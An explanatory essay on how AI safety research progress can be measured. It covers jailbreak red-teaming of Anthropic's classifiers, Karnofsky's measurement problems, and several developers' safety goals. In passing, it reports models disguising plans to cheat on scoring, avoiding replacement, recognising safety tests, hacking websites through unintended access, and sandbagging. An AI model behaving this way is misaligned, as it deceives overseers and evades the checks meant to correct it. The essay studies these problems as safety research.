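# Measuring progress in AI safety research when its results and its effect on risk are uncertain

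## What counts as progress in safety research, and why is it hard to see?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. The companies that build the largest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ teams to do this research, as do universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations. Anyone who pays for it has to decide what it should aim at, whether it is succeeding and when to stop. In most engineering, the product's performance eventually settles these questions. Safety research is harder to judge because it is meant to lower the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly.

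The field is broad. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities on which more than 100 participants from 11 countries gave comments, divide its technical part into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- A classifier that blocks weapons advice. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. This one reads the exchange between a user and a chatbot and stops the answer if it would help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon.
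- A method for finding hidden goals in a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models, lists "alignment audits" among its protections. The auditors examine whether a model has dangerous goals that could lead it to sabotage the organisation using it.
- A theory of oversight. If AI systems outgrow the people who check them, weaker systems may have to supervise stronger ones. Song and colleagues point to a group at MIT that has outlined how to quantify the reliability of such an arrangement.

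Success looks different in each case. The classifier either stops a test attack or lets it through. If an audit finds no hidden goal, the model may not have one, or the auditors may have missed it. The theory of oversight concerns machines that mostly do not exist yet.

### From money to lower risk

A research project uses money, staff and computing power to produce an output, such as a paper, a tool or a trained classifier. If a developer uses the output in real systems, it may lead to an outcome, meaning a change in how AI systems behave or in how well their developers protect them. That outcome may then reduce risk, making harm less likely or less severe than it would have been without the work.

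| Link in the chain | What a developer can observe | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Budgets, headcount, computer time | How much of the work would have happened anyway |
| Outputs | Papers, tools, test results | Whether the results hold outside the test |
| Use | Which products run the tool | Whether some traffic bypasses it |
| Outcomes | Refusals, blocked accounts, effort needed to break in | What unnoticed attackers achieved |
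| Risk reduction | Almost nothing directly | The chance and size of harm, with the work and without it |

The weapons classifier is a good case to follow along the chain, because Anthropic has published something about nearly every link. Its researchers wanted to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model used the list to write example questions and answers of both kinds, and the team translated and paraphrased these to produce more. They then trained two classifiers on the examples, one that checks what the user types and another that scores the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off midway.

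To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many requests to be practical, so the researchers built a version that refused far fewer. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it used 23.7% more computation.

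These measure an output well, but only for particular systems facing particular attackers. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* further attacks on a classifier system of the older design. After an average of 27 hours of work, testers had found four jailbreaks that drew answers to every target question with half the detail of an unguarded model. The replacement system held up better. In over 1,700 hours, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's, and the system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

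Anthropic began using the classifiers in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", a stricter tier of safeguards in the company's safety policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with models to provide training feedback. The gap lasted eleven months and involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Better scores on jailbreak tests would not have revealed it, because the fault was in where the classifiers ran, not in how well they worked.

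There is some real-world evidence about outcomes. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by WDBO, that Anthropic had blocked efforts to use its models for malicious purposes, including research that could have led to biological weapons. So people do try to misuse models, but we can't tell from the number of blocked attempts how many others succeeded unnoticed.

The last link rests on argument. Sharma and colleagues write that they "believe" preventing universal jailbreaks "would significantly reduce real-world CBRN risks once these risks become substantial". They argue that a non-expert needs reliable answers because they cannot check them, help with most of the many steps, and specifics where a textbook gives generalities, and that a universal jailbreak supplies all of these. This threat model (an account of who could cause a harm, and by what steps) is plausible,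 but the 405 testers measured only how hard it is to extract text, not how many people would go on to build a weapon with it.

### Metrics, targets and indicators

A metric is a quantity that somebody tracks, such as the share of test attacks a classifier refuses. A target is a value or state to reach, usually by a set date, such as 99% by December. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The same number can serve as all three. For example, the refusal rate is a metric once someone records it, and it becomes a proxy when someone treats it as evidence of how real attackers would fare.

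Managers also distinguish between leading and lagging indicators. A lagging indicator records a result after the fact, as road deaths do for traffic policy. A leading indicator, such as the share of drivers who wear seat belts, changes earlier and helps to anticipate the result. Officials can rely on seat-belt counts because they have decades of death figures to check them against. For catastrophic AI risk, the lagging indicator would be the catastrophe itself. There is no record of such events, and safety research aims to prevent any from occurring. Safety researchers therefore depend almost entirely on leading indicators that nobody has been able to check against the final result. (Research on making models more capable is easier to measure, because researchers can check whether a program runs.) Song and colleagues add that the measuring tools are immature, and that existing tests often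 fail to capture abstract qualities such as deception, even when presented as measures of them.

### The event that does not happen

When safety research succeeds, the result is an event that does not happen. Crediting the research requires knowing what would have happened without it, and this counterfactual cannot be observed. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack may mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody capable tried, or that the models would have been of little help anyway. Even Anthropic had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed its new safeguards when the company switched them on, as *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains.

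Even the choice of comparison is open to dispute. Sharma and colleagues describe their goal as safeguards that enable the wide deployment of models with advanced scientific capabilities. The classifier lowers risk compared with releasing such a model unguarded, but if it was what made the release acceptable, it may have raised risk somewhat compared with not releasing the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which studies actual misuse, uses a similar contrast when it defines "uplift" as the additional harm caused with AI beyond what would have occurred without it. Investigators of actual misuse can at least examine the attacker's conduct, but there is no such record for an attack that never happened.

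The months when the contractor platforms ran without filters resemble a natural experiment. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had a model search every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate test attacks. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Since there was apparently little misuse even without the safeguard, a lack of visible misuse on the public side is poor evidence that the classifier works. The classifier may still be useful, because contractors are not the general public and most of their conversations were short.

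How poor can be worked out. Suppose the hazard, meaning the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before, is either 1% or 0.1%, and that an observer starts by thinking the two equally likely. A quiet year has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.999 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 1% hypothesis after one quiet year is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.498.

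Suppose an observer thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After one year without a catastrophe, the observer's probability for the higher risk falls from 50% to about 49.8%. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds on the higher risk by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, so halving the odds takes about 77 years. Ten quiet years, a long time in this industry, lower the probability only to 47.7%. A single catastrophe in the first year would instead raise it to about 91%.

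Cutting risk tenfold would be an extraordinary achievement for a research programme, but the cut would be almost impossible to detect from this evidence for decades. The calculation also makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes the hazard stays constant. Developers replace their models every few months, so the risk in year 77 would differ from the risk originally being estimated.

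Researchers can learn faster from less severe incidents because they are more frequent. If a lesser incident has a yearly probability of either 10% or 1%, the odds in favour of 10% halve after a little over seven years without an incident, provided somebody would notice one. If the chance of detection is only one in five, the same halving takes about 38 years. Detection has also failed in practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Nobody at the company noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, paraphrases Anthropic's reasoning on covert misbehaviour as "absence of evidence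 is evidence of absence". That inference is sound, but the evidence is weaker when the misbehaviour is easier to hide. The post describes sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, as inherently hard to detect.

### Karnofsky's four difficulties

People who work on nuclear accidents or pandemics also have to deal with rare events and missing counterfactuals. AI adds the difficulty that the system being tested may respond to the test. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy whose wife is Anthropic's president, describes the problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He wishes AI safety were like car safety, where a manufacturer can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen on the road. If a fault is missed, the usual worst case is some accidents and a recall. He instead compares AI to a scenario from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in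 which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it based on an interview or a work trial. The applicants include honest candidates, flatterers and crooks. Karnofsky identifies four difficulties in measuring AI safety.

The Lance Armstrong problem is that good behaviour and the appearance of good behaviour look alike. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but more than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career. Suppose a developer changes its training method and then catches its model in fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would get caught. Researchers have since seen a real model become better at deceiving, though they can only know of cases that someone caught. Song and colleagues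 describe a system at OpenAI that openly stated its plans to cheat on the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it kept making them but learned to disguise them.

The King Lear problem is that developers can only test an AI system while they are in charge of it. It is named after Shakespeare's king, who divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him and discovers their contempt once they hold power. A system that behaves well during testing might behave differently if it had a real opportunity to take control, and nobody can cleanly stage that opportunity in a test. Nobody has observed the full problem, but parts of it have appeared. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and Song and colleagues note that current systems have in certain scenarios used what limited means they had to avoid replacement.

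The lab mice problem is now the most out of date. Karnofsky compared safety research to studying human medicine on mice alone, because the AI systems of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him. He was not even sure that one could learn to deceive its supervisors if researchers deliberately trained it to. The OpenAI case removes that doubt, and developers now also build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Anthropic used such exercises in arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the company's assessment of it. Karnofsky expected the difficulty to be temporary, but he worried that by the time suitable systems existed, events would be moving too fast for researchers to study them properly. There are signs of acceleration. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic merges into its products,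 and that the company considers its research significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

Another difficulty is the first contact problem: methods that work on systems of roughly human ability may fail on systems far beyond it, just as we couldn't be confident in any plan for meeting extraterrestrials. This is still conjecture, since no such system exists to observe. But a milder version of the problem has already appeared, as models become too capable for existing tests to measure their progress. In the August 2026 assessment, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was "less confident" in its judgement of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability.

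## What objectives have AI developers set for safety research?

Because nobody can measure a reduction in catastrophic risk, AI developers have set other objectives for their safety research. OpenAI promised a quantity of computing power and set itself a four-year deadline to solve a problem. Anthropic's chief executive set a target date for a scientific result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both made safeguards a condition of releasing more capable models, and Google DeepMind has also published a long research agenda without dates. These objectives differ most in what would count as failure, and some of them would be very hard to fail.

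### Superalignment: a fifth of the computers, for four years

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. OpenAI also set a goal of solving the core technical challenges within the same four years, by July 2027.

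OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help grade work that people find hard to judge, search models automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. In a footnote, OpenAI said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a reasonable test for a problem nobody knew how to measure, but it has no defined threshold for success. OpenAI also named no intermediate result that an outsider could have used, in 2025 for example, to judge whether the work was on course.

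The compute pledge was almost as vague, though it looks much easier to check. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), a Fortune article, draws on half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. One said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

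The difference is large, and it grows with the company. The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the company's total rose. If the total doubled every year, it would be eight times the 2023 level by the fourth year, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of OpenAI's compute. On the 5% reading, the share would be about 0.6%. On the reading that leaves most of the pledged compute for the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute until July 2026 and still kept the pledge.

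It was also somewhat unclear who should receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their alignment work too. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

His sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. It drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most of the sources thought the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. One thought the shortage had existed from the start. The pledge seems to have depended on Sutskever, whom the sources described as the only member of the team with enough standing to argue for its share.

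Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Sharon Goldman (2024), also writing in Fortune, cited a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of the company's broader research. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. By then the team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

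The team lasted about ten months of a planned forty-eight. If the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI provided far fewer resources than it had pledged. When it closed the team, OpenAI announced no conclusion about the scientific goal. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead described an approach that put more weight on testing the models then in development and less on theory about future ones. Even providing all the promised compute would not have shown that the research had succeeded.

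### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Modern models consist of vast quantities of numbers that training adjusts and nobody designs in detail, so developers cannot tell just by inspecting them why a model gave a particular answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a target of reaching the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

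In a longer forecast in the same essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. He seems to have based the nearer date on when he thought the tool would be needed. He expected that AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

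At the time, Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had mapped 3% or less of them. Researchers had also traced by hand a few "circuits", chains of features that carry out steps of reasoning, but he expected a model to contain millions.

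Judging whether the target has been met requires a detection rate, which is the number of problems found divided by the number present. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, but researchers can use model organisms, whose flaws they planted themselves. Anthropic had tried this once when Amodei wrote. One group gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other groups tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools.

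A real test of the target would need many such models and a comparison with investigators who lack the tools. If investigators with the tools found 80 of 100 planted flaws and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 clean models, that might pass for "reliably" and "most". But if investigators without the tools found 78, interpretability would have added very little, and it is unclear from Amodei's wording whether the target would count as met. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

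Progress since then has been uneven. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, feature mapping had run into problems by 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. In practical work such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well as the maps.

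Newer tools have found signs that a model can recognize a safety test without saying so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a pair of programs from Anthropic, one of which turns a model's internal numbers into an English description while the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Anthropic used them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, but the descriptions included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tools registered signs of this recognition at a rate above 5%, while the model's own text hardly ever mentioned it. The method's weakness is that training rewards the programs for rebuilding the numbers accurately, which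 doesn't guarantee that the English description is true.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire went further, arguing that most neurons in large language models have a single readable meaning after all. His preliminary audit of one open model, Qwen3-32B, put the share at roughly 90% by his way of counting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work important but warned that the 90% figure was not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7% and did not show that interpretability would soon be solved. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a more excited account of the same claim, still called the field "very far from being solved". Even if Cammarata is right, someone who knows what every neuron responds to still has to work out which combinations amount to a plan to deceive.

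In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically pursued a full understanding of how models work, but had moved over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after incidents. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

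This shift moves the team away from the complete scan in Amodei's longer-term forecast, but arguably towards the 2027 target, since detecting problems doesn't require a full map. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, reports that all the company's recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, include evidence from interpretability. This shows that Anthropic regularly uses the tools, but not what fraction of problems they catch. At the end of 2026, Anthropic had therefore not shown that it had met the target, though it had another year if "by 2027" means by the end of that year.

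### Safeguards as a condition

Some objectives take effect when models reach a certain capability instead of on a set date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and defines two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new routes to such harm. OpenAI commits to not releasing a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development as well.

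Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy take a similar approach. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches a misuse level, the company writes a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe), and a governance body reviews it before general release.

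This objective gives the researchers a deadline that others set, because safeguards against a "High" model must be ready whenever the company's other teams produce one, which might be in two years or next month. While the models stay below the threshold, the company meets the objective without doing anything. Once a model crosses it, the company can fail by releasing the model without adequate safeguards, or by not noticing the crossing because its tests underestimate the model's capabilities. A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold can switch the safeguards on early, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

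The word "sufficiently" is a weakness because OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough, with advice from an internal safety group. It has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promises to say so publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Each week of the pause costs the company money and could let competitors overtake it. This gives the company a strong reason to finish the safeguards, but also a reason to feel confident too early. Outsiders cannot easily dispute a statement of confidence without knowing what the safeguards are or which tests they passed.

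### An agenda without dates

Google DeepMind's fullest statement of its research aims is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues. The paper considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four sources of harm: misuse by people, misalignment of the AI, honest mistakes, and structural problems that arise when many people and systems interact and nobody is clearly at fault. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

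Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose finding out which dangerous capabilities a model has, then restricting access, monitoring use and protecting the model from theft. Against misalignment, they propose that developers first try to train a model that does what they intend, with AI systems helping people to supervise it. Developers would then add monitoring and access limits that would still work if the training had failed. Shah and colleagues favour methods that a developer could quickly add to its existing systems, because they don't know how soon AGI will come.

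If a document lists research but sets no targets, readers can judge only whether the company pursues the listed work and whether the list was right. The advantage is that researchers can drop a line of work without breaking a promise. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for mapping features, after they had done worse than a simpler method at recognising harmful requests. A team that had publicly promised to complete the feature map by a certain date might have found that change harder to announce.

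### Are capability goals more specific?

In October 2025 Altman announced two goals for OpenAI's own research: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to meet them. As announced, the goals were no more exact than Amodei's target, since "intern" is as vague as "most". In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal on time. Others may dispute the measurements, but the definition made the goal specific enough to assess.

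At least one safety goal is more specific than this. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The company had only "moderate confidence" of success, and it recorded the goal as complete in October 2026.

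The red-teaming goal has a deadline, a comparison group and a condition for failure. It could include all three because outsiders were already attacking the classifiers, and their results provided a benchmark. Alignment research has no comparable group ready to test against. In the same month, Anthropic retired its alignment goal in its current form to consider which alignment goals would be most effective. The red-teaming goal, like the research intern goal, describes an output.

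### What outsiders require

In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued against making interpretability scans compulsory, partly because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and suggested that California move in that direction. The state did roughly this with SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computation.

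The European Union went somewhat further in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a voluntary international standard for managing AI in any kind of organisation, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which has no legal force. A panel of independent experts awards the index's grades.

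| | Practices | Results |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | A written framework, risk assessment, incident reports, and estimates of when models will pass the next risk tier | Developers go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, by criteria they define |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents to the state | No required level of safety |
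| ISO/IEC 42001 | Objectives that are measurable "if practicable", each with resources, a responsible person, a completion date and a way to evaluate results | Whatever the organisation chooses |
| AI Safety Index | Published policies, risk assessments, protection for whistle-blowers, plans for controlling advanced AI | Scores on some safety benchmarks |

The clause in ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to ordinary good management. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge would have met it poorly, because nobody had specified how to count the compute. But a company could satisfy an auditor with a measurable objective that has little to do with preventing catastrophe, such as training all its staff in AI ethics by June.

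Only the EU code makes going ahead conditional on a judgement about risk. Under the code, developers are to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do something close to this in their frameworks, but under the code a regulator can ask for the reasoning. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies some reason to promise only what they are sure of delivering.

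In the December 2025 Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people. The experts mostly graded what companies had made public, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better plan before making any model safer, and would get little credit for good unpublished work.

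## What happened when Anthropic published dated safety goals and graded itself?

Until February 2026, Anthropic based its main safety goals on what would keep the risk from its models acceptably low. It then switched to goals it thought it could reach by a given date, published them and began reporting the results. Few developers have documented either approach in such detail, though nearly all of the record comes from Anthropic and its staff.

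### Goals derived from acceptable risk

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Like the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, it tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic called the tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Under the policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

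In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment to measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy at first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on it also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

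The policy made safeguards a requirement for launching new models, which Anthropic hoped would get them built sooner. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that the thresholds would help people agree on when AI had become dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed.

Agreement about the level of danger was harder to reach. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A policy that bases safeguards on the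 level of risk works only if someone can determine that level.

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, so he is partly judging his own work. But he reports failures as well as successes, and the results he describes vary widely by goal.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked best for jailbreaks. He believes it led Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because of the policy. Other staff then had to build the classifiers into products, keep costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were failing, decide on exemptions and get partner companies to run the same filters. These people had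 different managers and other priorities, and a goal that leadership had publicly declared gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The coordination also had a large gap on the contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that the setting that kept the classifiers off there also turned off logging, so nobody could find the problem later without going back to the raw transcripts.

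Anthropic argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protections met the ASL-3 standard for released models. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it showed the company where its protections were weakest. When staff later considered changing a safeguard, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next edition.

"ASL-3 security" was less successful because people at Anthropic interpreted it in two ways. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) should be unable to steal them. Karnofsky considers this unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. He believes Anthropic would probably have met this weaker standard even without one of its main security projects,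 which limits how much data can leave the company's network. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Anthropic settled on the weaker reading in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3 and had to meet the standard. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* justifies the change on the grounds that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This argument is reasonable, but the timing will make it hard for Anthropic to persuade outsiders that the change was only a correction.

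The goals for ASL-4 and ASL-5 were out of reach. Anthropic had not fully defined them, but staff generally understood that they would require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Leadership thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. The research institute RAND had described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to prepare in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

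Karnofsky says that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or they could improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. The goals also put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which would hurt the company badly and, he thought, do little good for the public. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. He doesn't think the company's judgments were unreasonable, but outsiders would have had trouble checking them.

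From these cases, Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works well as a forcing function if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that reaching it should still look worthwhile later compared with other uses of the same effort. Jailbreak resistance was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. ASL-3 security had two readings, one achievable but not very ambitious and the other ambitious but not achievable.

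Karnofsky doesn't think a company can choose goals this way and also derive them from what would keep absolute risk low. So a company could meet every goal it sets and still run a high risk, because what it can achieve may not be enough.

### Eight months of results

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap and to discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports. The roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them, but it promises to try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

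The table below covers every goal that Anthropic had closed by 24 November 2026, when its latest update was from 19 October. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and its archive, *Previous goals* (2026). "Activity" means work that staff carry out, regardless of the result.

| Closed goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | High | Complete on 29 March | Output |
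| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two projects under way by 2 April | Activity |
| Secure research environment: list the components needed and analyse costs and timelines | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security | Output |
| Provable inference: build a prototype that ties a model's answers to a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | None | Complete | Output |
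| Develop and share ambitious policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | None | Complete, in Anthropic's view, with its *Advanced AI Framework* of June | Output |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Complete on 6 October 2026 | Output |
| Uphold Claude's constitution through checks on training data and tests of behaviour | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly met; retired on 19 October | Mostly activity |

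Anthropic counts six of the seven goals as complete, and none of those six is an outcome. It could hardly have missed two of them except through neglect, since any large company can write an internal report or choose a project. The data retention goal did include a next step, which was to publish a new goal within six weeks of the report or announce that it wasn't doing so. In May Anthropic announced that it wouldn't publish one, because it was starting a major project on data retention anyway and thought other internal processes would be enough to drive it.

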